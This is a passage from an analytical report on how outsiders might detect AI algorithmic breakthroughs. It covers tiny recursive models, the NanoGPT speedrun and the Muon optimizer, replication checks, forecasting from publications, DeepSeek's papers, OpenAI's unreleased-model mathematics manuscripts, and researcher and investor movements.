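In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept the loop but dropped the brain analogy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, which alternates between updating a draft answer and updating its working notes. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 15.8% and 1.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. *Less is More* won the first-place paper award in *ARC Prize 2025*.

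The model's tiny parameter count makes it look much more efficient than it was. Training took about three days on four H100s, or around 4 × 10^20 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, which is ten times the total Barnett calculated for the original transformer paper. The network is also small enough to run many times on each puzzle, and it did so on 1,000 altered copies of each.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public copy of TRM and found that it depends on identification numbers, as HRM does. It solved 40% of the puzzles with the correct numbers and none with blank or random ones. Repeated revision at test time also added little, raising the score from 38.25% after the first round to 40.5% at the end.

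Researchers have since produced many variants. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, November 2026) reported 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 with a simpler design. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) had reached 53.8% and 16.0%, but with a deeper network and twice as many passes through the data. Leading language models have passed 90% on both tests.

Some researchers have also looked for benefits outside puzzles. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) compared a recursive model of about 28 million parameters with an ordinary one of equal depth. The recursive model was less prone to overfitting (memorising training data instead of learning patterns that carry over), but it was not more capable. Less overfitting may still be useful when data are scarce. After 17 months, however, nobody has shown that the method improves general-purpose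 models, which counts against calling it a breakthrough.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public speed contests solve the problem of missing baselines. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100s. They may change almost anything about the model and its training, but not the text or its order. They must repeat the run enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

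The early records below come from Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page from February 2025.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting script |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better settings and a newer way of encoding word positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the architecture |
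| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Faster attention over longer passages, after other gains |
| 16 January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Many small improvements |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many small improvements |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | AI-assisted research |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the 2025 figure of 2 minutes 20 seconds and notes that many of the latest improvements had appeared only in the contest's code. Wang (2026) reported the June 2026 record in a post on X.

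Training became about 35 times faster in two years, or a little under 6× a year. That happens to match the central estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues, but the contest also rewards pure engineering. One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software the script runs on. The organisers later banned a setting that saved three seconds of timed training but added 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

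Still, better learning accounts for much of the speedup. By early 2025, the winning script needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a nearly 14-fold reduction, while training time had fallen 15-fold.

Progress also slowed. Entrants achieved a 15-fold speedup in the first eight months but only a further 2.3-fold in the next 16 or so. A new contest usually starts from a plain script, so the first entrants can add well-known improvements. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026) set up a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data and reported an 81-fold speedup over their starting script. A large speedup early in a contest is therefore weak evidence of a new idea. A sudden gain after a long plateau is stronger evidence, because many people have already tried to improve the record.

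AI agents now enter these contests. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked for two weeks on a version where the goal is to reach the target in the fewest training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The search used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, for a gain of 2%. In later runs, reported in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps. Agents that can make thousands of attempts will produce many more small records, and somebody will have to repeat the best runs to tell which gains are real and which are luck.

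### Muon, from a contest to a trillion parameters

The speedrun's most influential result is Muon, an optimizer, which is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. Keller Jordan and others developed it partly through an earlier speed contest on small images.

The usual optimizer, Adam, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. The proposed change to a matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and a few strong directions often dominate. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones. Calculating the directions exactly would be too slow, so Muon applies this formula to the matrix five times, which has the following effect on each strength s:

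new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 1 ends at about 0.70, so two directions that differed tenfold in strength now count almost equally. The calculation adds less than 2% to the training time.

In October 2024, Muon cut the contest record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speedup of 1.26×. Four other early records brought larger speedups, but Muon was promising because it could replace the optimizer in almost any large language model, while some of the other changes suited only the small model used in the contest.

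Within weeks, the organisers used the October version of the script, which included Muon, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as many as in the contest. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233, compared with $576 using a standard script. This 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the roughly 3.5-fold saving for the small model, though the two comparisons used different tests.

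In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, after two adjustments to keep it stable in larger models. The company used Muon in a training run of about 10^23 FLOP. In July, it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so the run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The first sign of Muon's advantage had come nine months before K2's release, in runs about 600,000 times smaller than K2's.

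The size of Muon's saving is less certain. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned the competing optimizers more carefully and found that optimizers of Muon's type were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's use of Muon shows that it works in very large runs, but doesn't show that it halves the compute they need. Even halving the compute would equal only four or five months of progress at 6× a year. The contest identified a useful method early and with little compute, but the improvement was much smaller than a breakthrough.

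Such improvements have helped make it much cheaper to match GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the speedrun's starting script, said he could do it in three hours for about $73, while the original training run cost about $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited many of the latest gains to the speedrun. Cheaper and faster chips account for part of the 600-fold saving, so the gain from better methods is smaller.

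### Four causes of false alarms

Distillation makes a small training run look efficient because the run's compute figure leaves out the compute spent on the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of about 33×, but the total is 103% of BERT's training compute once BERT's own training is included. Distillation does reduce the compute needed to copy existing abilities, which matters for regulators, but it is not evidence that someone could have reached those abilities from scratch with little compute.

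A small model can score high on a test if the questions or answers were in its training data, which is called test contamination. Rylan Schaeffer made this point in a 2023 parody by training a model with 1 million parameters on the test sets of standard benchmarks and reporting perfect scores. The training data had fewer than 100,000 tokens, and one pass through it would take an H100 about a thousandth of a second. The effect is smaller in real cases. When Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match a popular test of school mathematics, some models scored up to 8 points lower on them, while the leading models' scores hardly changed.

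Narrow training can produce a high score without anything improper, but the score is weak evidence of ability on other tasks. HRM and TRM are the clearest examples. ARC Prize noted that networks trained this way are extremely small for their scores. Most of the language models they are compared with can also write, translate and program, so part of the small networks' apparent efficiency comes from not having those abilities.

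Heavy inference compute can also raise a model's score without adding to its training compute. TRM answers 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes the most common answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it scored 40% with this vote and 29.25% with a single attempt. The vote still takes little compute because the network is so small, but it could take far more with a much larger model.

### A checklist for replication

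An institute that sees a striking result could work through four checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Rerun the code with the same data and compute as the systems it supposedly beats. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, one successor to TRM had a published score of 97.5% after training on 3.8 million puzzles, with extra computation at test time. Glass and colleagues trained it on the 1,000 puzzles that TRM uses, and its best score averaged 20.5%. Rerunning can also help the older method. The same researchers found contradictory answers in TRM's training data for mazes, and correcting them raised its score from 85.3% to 94.5%.
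2. Remove or replace one component at a time, and tune the older method as carefully as the new one. This shows which idea deserves the credit, and therefore what to look for elsewhere. The answer can take time to settle. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that merging TRM's draft answer and working notes cut its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues later merged them successfully by making parts of the combined memory change slowly, and reached 91.2%.
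3. Test on new tasks, some of them similar to the originals and some quite different. A large drop on similar tasks suggests contamination or overfitting. Success on similar tasks and failure on different ones suggests a narrow method.
4. Train both methods at three or more scales, each at least ten times the last. Two measurements always fit a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so only a third can test the trend. If the gain is 2× at 10^17 FLOP and 3× at 10^18, it should be about 4.5× at 10^19. A result of 2× would suggest that the growth was noise or had already stopped.

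The last check is inexpensive. One H100 can complete a run at each of those three scales in a total of under eight hours. Comparing two methods with 20 settings each would take about 310 hours and cost less than $1,000 at the price Karpathy paid. Some of this work could eventually be automated, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* already uses 19 speedrun records to test whether AI agents can reproduce a known improvement.

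Speed limits these checks more than money does. ARC Prize published its analysis of HRM about ten weeks after the paper came out, which was fast enough for a puzzle solver but might be too slow for a method that a large company could adopt within days. If the developers release a model without the code, outsiders can do little more than the third check.

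## Papers, silences and results from unreleased models

Before anyone can replicate a promising result, someone has to notice it among thousands of new AI papers. Forecasting software can help by predicting which topics will grow. A sudden lack of papers on a topic, or published results from a model that outsiders cannot use, may point to work that companies keep secret.

DeepSeek's papers from the turn of 2026 described two new methods months before the company used them in a released model, but forecasting software would probably not have singled them out. In 1942, a Soviet physicist inferred from missing papers that a secret bomb project existed, but the same inference rarely works on companies that already publish little. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are strong evidence of a new capability but give little indication of what produced it.

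### Forecasting which topics will grow

IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, set up a programme called FUSE to find emerging technologies in the large number of papers and patents. IARPA assumed that these technologies leave measurable traces in this literature. Software would flag technical areas for analysts to review in depth.

Later systems usually group papers that cite each other or use similar language into clusters. They learn which patterns in a cluster's history came before rapid growth, then look for those patterns in current clusters. One such system predicted which clusters would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. In hundreds of thousands of test forecasts, it beat the accuracy benchmarks set for FUSE in six of nine major fields of science and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines.

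CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses similar forecasts to identify the AI topics it expects to be most active. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, fewer than 9% of clusters fall into the "extreme growth" class. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because a program that never predicted extreme growth would be right more than 91% of the time. Analysts need to know how many of the flagged clusters do grow that fast. If a program caught 60% of the extreme-growth clusters and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag about 100 of every 1,000 clusters, 54 of them correctly.

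Science4Cast, a 2021 competition, set entrants the narrower task of predicting which pairs of AI concepts would appear together for the first time in future papers. The organisers turned AI papers from 1994 to 2017 into a network of 64,719 concepts, linking two concepts if both had appeared in the same title or abstract (Valente, 2022, *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power*).

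The usual score for this task, AUC, is the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) found that software could predict almost perfectly which pairs would gain at least three links.

Even a very high AUC can leave an analyst with far too many pairs to read. The network contains about 2.1 billion possible pairs. With an AUC of 0.99, the average true link would rank below 1% of the false ones, or about 21 million pairs. The top of the list may be much more accurate than this average suggests, but the easiest pairs to predict are seldom surprising.

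Predicting which topics will become busy also differs from spotting an important idea, because a breakthrough may begin as a single paper and its topic grows only after other researchers recognise its value. Science4Cast could only pair concepts that already existed. CSET's map adds new papers to existing clusters and, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, does not capture how topics branch or merge over time. A paper that opened a new line of research would at first look like just another paper in an existing cluster.

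Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) introduced a benchmark for a harder task, which includes predicting what future papers will contribute. For now, the forecasts are most useful for deciding which topics expert readers should cover. Any government could afford to run them because they rely on published papers. However, most of the growth they flag would be unrelated to a breakthrough.

### DeepSeek's papers before V4

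DeepSeek is a good test of what expert readers could learn from a lab's papers, because it publishes many of its methods and later describes which ones its models use. On the last day of 2025, it released a paper whose 19 authors included its founder, Liang Wenfeng (The Star, *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release*, 2026). The paper, *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), proposed a new way to pass information between a model's layers.

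In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running record called the residual stream. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance suggested using several parallel streams and letting the model learn how to mix them. In simplified form:

new streams = B × old streams + layer output

where B is a table of mixing weights. If each row of B sums to 1.2, a signal of equal strength in every stream grows 1.2-fold at each layer and about 3,000-fold after 44 layers. Xie and colleagues measured peaks of about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, and its training became unstable.

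Their method, mHC, allows no negative weights and makes every row and column of B sum to 1. Mixing can then move the signal between streams but cannot amplify it. In practice, approximation errors left a maximum gain of about 1.6.

With mHC, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.0 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the standard design, and training took 6.7% longer. ByteDance's original version had already reached 48.9, so most of the improvement came from the older idea. The relative advantage shrank slightly as models grew from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters, so there was no sign in these tests of the growing gains that made the transformer so important.

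Two weeks later, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) described Engram, a large table in which a model looks up short sequences of tokens, such as names and set phrases, instead of using several layers to work out what they mean. In runs of 6 × 10^20 FLOP, the loss fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109 when the table was given about a fifth of the parameters that the model leaves idle for any one token. A hundred H100s could complete such a run in about four hours.

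Engram improves a model in a way that compute tracking would miss. Enlarging Engram's lookup table adds parameters, but the model reads only a few entries for each token, so training compute hardly changes. Cheng and colleagues found that loss kept falling as the table grew. They also moved a 100-billion-parameter table from the AI chips to ordinary computer memory, which slowed the model by less than 3%.

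*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a June paper, describes a preview of the company's next main model. V4 used mHC, the Muon optimizer and a new version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which lets the model consult only part of a long text at each step. The paper mentions Engram's approach only as a direction for future work. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists Engram among that model's architectural extensions.

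| Method | First DeepSeek paper | First released model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | February 2025 | V3.2, by December 2025 | At most ten months |
| mHC | 31 December 2025 | V4, by June 2026 | At most six months |
| Engram | 13 January 2026 | V4.1-Flash, 10 September 2026 | Almost eight months |

The lead time was useful, but readers could easily misjudge when DeepSeek would adopt a method. Shortly before V4's expected release, Recode China AI's *DeepSeek’s Next Move* predicted that V4 would include sparse attention, mHC and Engram. The newsletter also cited references to Engram in DeepSeek's code. It was right about sparse attention and mHC, but about six months early on Engram.

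The papers also left out a large part of V4's efficiency gain. DeepSeek presented V4's specific combination of attention methods in the same paper as the model. With a million tokens of text, the larger version of V4 needed 27% as much computation per token as V3.2.

An expert had several reasons to rank the two papers above most preprints. Both tested their method in models with 27 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues compared their model with a rival that had the same number of parameters and used the same compute. Xie and colleagues also mentioned large in-house training runs, which suggested that DeepSeek was already considering mHC for its own models. Checking for these signs takes minutes, although many papers that show them will still prove unimportant.

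Growth in the number of papers would have come too late as a sign. *cmHC* (2026), a November paper on the same problem, cites at least five other variants of constrained hyper-connections, but by then V4 had been public for at least about five months. Neither mHC nor Engram looks like a breakthrough on the published evidence, so the case is a better test of how much warning papers give than of whether readers would recognise a much larger advance.

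### When papers stop appearing

Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign physics journals for new work on fission. Fission had been one of the busiest topics in physics just before the war, but he found almost nothing, and the field's leading scientists seemed to have stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

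Flerov was right, and his letter came more than three years before the first American test. The Soviet government approved atomic research later in 1942, but its spies had also reported on Western work, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

His inference worked because silence was so unusual. In terms of probability:

odds after the silence = odds before it × P(silence with a secret project) / P(silence without one)

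Suppose the initial probability of a secret breakthrough is 10%, and 90% of secret breakthroughs lead to silence. If an active field would otherwise go quiet only 5% of the time, silence raises the probability to 67%. If the companies involved publish nothing on the topic 80% of the time anyway, silence raises it only to 11%.

Most leading AI companies are closer to the second case. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and training method from its 2023 report on the model. In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. These companies still publish many papers, but the number of papers is a poor measure of how openly they discuss the methods behind their best models.

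DeepSeek publishes much more about its methods. In about two months from the end of December 2025, it released at least five technical papers: those on mHC and Engram, a revised account of its R1 model, and papers on document reading and on running models more efficiently. If a company publishes an average of r papers a month, independently of each other, then

P(no papers in t months) = e^(−rt)

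If a company averages r papers a month, the chance that it publishes none for t months falls below 5% when rt exceeds 3. At 2.5 papers a month, five weeks of silence would be unusual. At two relevant papers a year, the silence would have to last 18 months, which is longer than DeepSeek took to put any of the three methods into a released model.

Papers tend to cluster around conferences and product launches, so an observer should usually wait longer than the formula suggests. DeepSeek's five papers covered different subjects, so silence on just one would take longer to notice. Someone watching 100 topics at the 5% level would expect about five false alarms in each period.

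A company may also go quiet because its work has failed. According to Recode China AI, DeepSeek had reportedly planned to release V4 and a second reasoning model in the first half of 2025. By one account, the delay was due to Liang's dissatisfaction with the results, and by another, to failed training runs on Huawei chips. The delay was therefore probably not a sign of a secret advance.

Anyone with a good database of papers can look for gaps in publication. The strongest sign would be if several companies and universities that had published regularly on a narrow topic all stopped at about the same time.

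### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

A company that hides its methods may still show what its models can do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unnamed, unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much compute as three hours of thinking by the commercial ChatGPT Pro.

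The public still could not use the model on 29 November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on the release of the manuscripts. The manuscripts had therefore given outsiders at least 54 days' warning of the model's abilities. OpenAI had also claimed in September that the model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it did not name them, so nobody could check the claim.

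### What outsiders could infer

The best evidence of capability comes from proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 checked proofs. Even if many of the other manuscripts are wrong, that many checked proofs would be hard to explain without an ability to do research-level mathematics.

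Lean can't show that the formal statement matches the original question, that nobody had answered the question before, or that the answer matters. Mathematicians still have to check these things, as an earlier false alarm shows. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems did not know about.

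The model's success rate is also uncertain. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a family may answer more than one problem, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures as well, which would show what kinds of problem the model still cannot solve.

Outsiders learned much less about the method. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the compute used for each problem. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

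The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only 10 families. Two prominent results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure. The most impressive manuscripts may therefore be a poor guide to what the model does with a single prompt.

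The compute figure is hard to interpret too. If three hours of ChatGPT Pro used eight H100s at the speed assumed earlier, the average result would take about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. With 100 chips it would take 4.3 × 10^20. We can't infer the training compute from either figure.

If the three-hour average is accurate, huge amounts of inference compute on each problem probably do not explain most of the results. The remaining explanations are a larger training run, more or better reinforcement learning, a new idea, or some combination. The manuscripts are consistent with all of them, so they are weak evidence of an algorithmic breakthrough.

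OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, is even harder to interpret. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model worked on it for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and checking. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians alleged OpenAI had used their data and ideas and spent about $15 million on compute. OpenAI denied the allegations.

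### What checking has found

Checks found mistakes within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the release, but the true error rate is probably much higher because few people had read the papers closely by then. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

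Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Poor writing slows the work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, described the release as the start of a new era.

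Anyone can read results like these, but the company decides which to publish and when. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing, which gave it a reason to publicise impressive work. Another company could use a similar model privately for months and publish nothing.

A government institute could learn more from testing the model for a few days than from reading hundreds more manuscripts, because its own mathematicians could set unpublished problems and record every failure. To find out whether a new method was responsible for the results, the institute would still need to know how much compute went into training the model, and it would need help from the people who built it.

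## Movement of researchers and investors' money

The people who build a model rarely describe its methods in public, but they change jobs and start companies, and investors sometimes see their work before anyone else. A sudden rush of researchers or money towards one idea could therefore be a sign of an unpublished result.

In the best-known cases from 2024 to 2026, researchers seem to have moved mainly because of pay, disputes or ideas that were already public. Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026 is the most interesting exception, because Nvidia had seen the company's unpublished research. Outsiders still can't tell whether that research contains a breakthrough.

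### Why people with inside knowledge might move

A researcher who sees a new method work far better than expected in an internal experiment may leave to start a company around it, and colleagues who know about the result may follow. An investor who examines the work may offer more money than the public evidence justifies.

But a breakthrough could also reduce departures, because employees who know about it often hold shares that they would lose by leaving early. A wave of resignations may therefore mean that insiders are disappointed.

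Most moves have more ordinary causes. A rival may offer more money, or colleagues may fall out. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Visa rules matter too. In September 2025, the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B work visas. Employees may also wait to leave until they can sell their shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Zvi, *AI #195*), so departures soon afterwards would be weak evidence of a discovery.

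Investors also follow fashion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research companies, or neolabs, that raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. If one of the 29 had made a breakthrough, a neolab picked at random would have about a 3% chance of being that one.

### What the data show, and when

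| Evidence | What it can show | Usual delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author affiliations | Where researchers work and with whom | Months or years, until the next paper | People who stop publishing |
| Professional profiles | Job changes, including junior ones | Days to months | Out-of-date profiles, and most of China |
| Company filings | Owners, directors and money raised | Weeks | Research staff and investors' reasons |
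| Press reports | Famous hires and large deals | Often days | Little-known specialists |

Employers can add to the delay. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing British staff not to work for a rival for up to a year.

The gaps are larger for China, where LinkedIn closed its last local service in 2023. Company records fill some of them. The research company Exovera (2025) listed the legal representatives of DeepSeek's affiliated companies and found that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held shares in almost all of these companies. Such records show who controls a company but not what its researchers have discovered. Exovera's profile also came too late to warn of the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, because it is dated 31 January 2025, 11 days after the release.

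### What affiliations revealed about DeepSeek

The most detailed study of DeepSeek's staff, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), came out three months after R1. It used OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, to look up the 223 people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point been at an American one. The median author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for those who wrote OpenAI's report on its o1 reasoning model. The 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501.

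Most of this evidence was available before January 2025. DeepSeek had published four of the five papers by then. It listed 105 people in research and engineering in May 2024 and 148 in December. An analyst could have seen that the team was well qualified and had grown by about 40% in seven months.

Nobody could have predicted R1 from any of this. The authors' papers were a better clue. A DeepSeek paper on mathematics from February 2024, not among the five, had introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm that R1 used. Few people in the West were looking that closely. Zegart said in a Hoover Institution interview that she began by watching the press coverage.

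The database also seems to confuse people who share a name. It lists some DeepSeek authors as currently affiliated with Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It also lists a DeepSeek author named Minghua Zhang as having spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University, which has a climate scientist of that name. Different Chinese names often look identical in Roman letters, so such errors could inflate both the citation counts and the number of researchers with American experience.

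In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update covering 356 authors and seven papers. Median citations had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 work. A team's prominence can therefore be a result of its success rather than an early sign of it.

In the update, 31 people again appear on every paper. They should be the same 31, since anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five. Yet Luo Fuli, a member of the original group, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi. Either DeepSeek kept crediting her or the analysts matched names differently the second time. Either way, anyone relying on the count would have missed a departure that the Chinese press covered at once.

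### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Peers's *What SSI’s $5 Billion Valuation Really Means* reported that SSI was three months old, with 10 staff and no product, when it raised its first $1 billion. By April 2025, it had raised another $2 billion and its valuation had risen from $5 billion to $32 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reported that SSI wanted to build models far more advanced than those of the leading companies.

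Investors could justify a large bet on Sutskever's start-up, SSI, from public facts alone, since he had helped to create AlexNet and had led research at OpenAI. "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke online after he voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributed investors' interest to his record and SSI's unusual approach. OODA Loop described the 2025 round as part of a general appetite for start-ups led by prominent researchers. Gross left SSI for Meta that summer, which is hard to reconcile with SSI already having a breakthrough, though Meta was offering extraordinary pay.

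The evidence became stronger in July 2026, when Nvidia announced an investment in SSI after "rare access" to its research, and Sutskever said that the research was worth scaling up. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) put the sum at $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. Compute trackers could therefore use the announcement to decide where to look before most of the new chips could arrive.

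Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argued that Nvidia would not have invested so much in SSI without reasonable certainty that the lab's work would lead to results. However, Nvidia also makes money when SSI buys its chips. It made a similar deal with another neolab, Thinking Machines Lab, combining an investment with a plan to deploy at least a gigawatt of the same hardware. If Nvidia would back every neolab with a breakthrough and half of the others, its investment would raise the probability that a given neolab has a breakthrough only from about 3% to about 7%.

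In August, investors' hints grew into speculation about a specific discovery. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected several of the claims. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in SSI, said he had tried the year's most important new model but did not name it. The commentator Andrew Curran repeated an unverified rumour that a company outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Gavin Baker, another SSI investor, had said earlier that SSI planned to release its first model in August.

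Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) went further, reporting that SSI's model apparently updated its own parameters while reading. A model that did this reliably would be a major advance. But Casado and Baker both had a financial interest in SSI, and neither gave outsiders anything to test. Singh's October article names a product for Thinking Machines but none for SSI, so the model also seems to have missed its expected date.

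### Meta and the author of Muon

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including several who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

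Meta was probably trying to buy knowledge that its rivals already had, because its Llama 4 models had disappointed users that April. The hiring was a sign that Meta might become more competitive, but it was poor evidence that the company had found a promising new method and was gathering a team to develop it. At least two of the recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, Zvi, in *AI #190*, described some of its benchmark scores as excellent but found their presentation suspicious.

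OpenAI's hiring of Keller Jordan, the main author of the Muon optimizer, had a clearer link to a particular method. He joined around the end of 2024, soon after Muon's speedrun record, and some observers guessed that OpenAI would use Muon to train GPT-5. The hire suggested that OpenAI valued his work, but Muon's code was already public, and following Jordan would not have led an observer to Moonshot AI, the first company known to use Muon in a very large run.

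### Companies built on a different approach

Some researchers leave because they think the field is going in the wrong direction. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) values the company at $5.1 billion. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post from one of its investors, describes a plan for an AI agent that would learn entirely from its own experience, with no pretraining and no imitation of people.

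These moves revealed little new about the ideas. LeCun had set out his approach in a 2022 paper, and Silver had argued for learning from experience in an April 2025 essay with Richard Sutton. The funding showed that investors would pay to test the ideas at scale. By late 2026, language models from established companies still held the top scores on the main tests, so neither start-up had visibly changed the trend.

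If Silver's approach works, it could also make compute harder to estimate. An agent that learns from simulated experience has no fixed training text, so analysts could not use the usual formula based on parameters and tokens without knowing how long the agent had trained.

### How rarely a move points to a breakthrough

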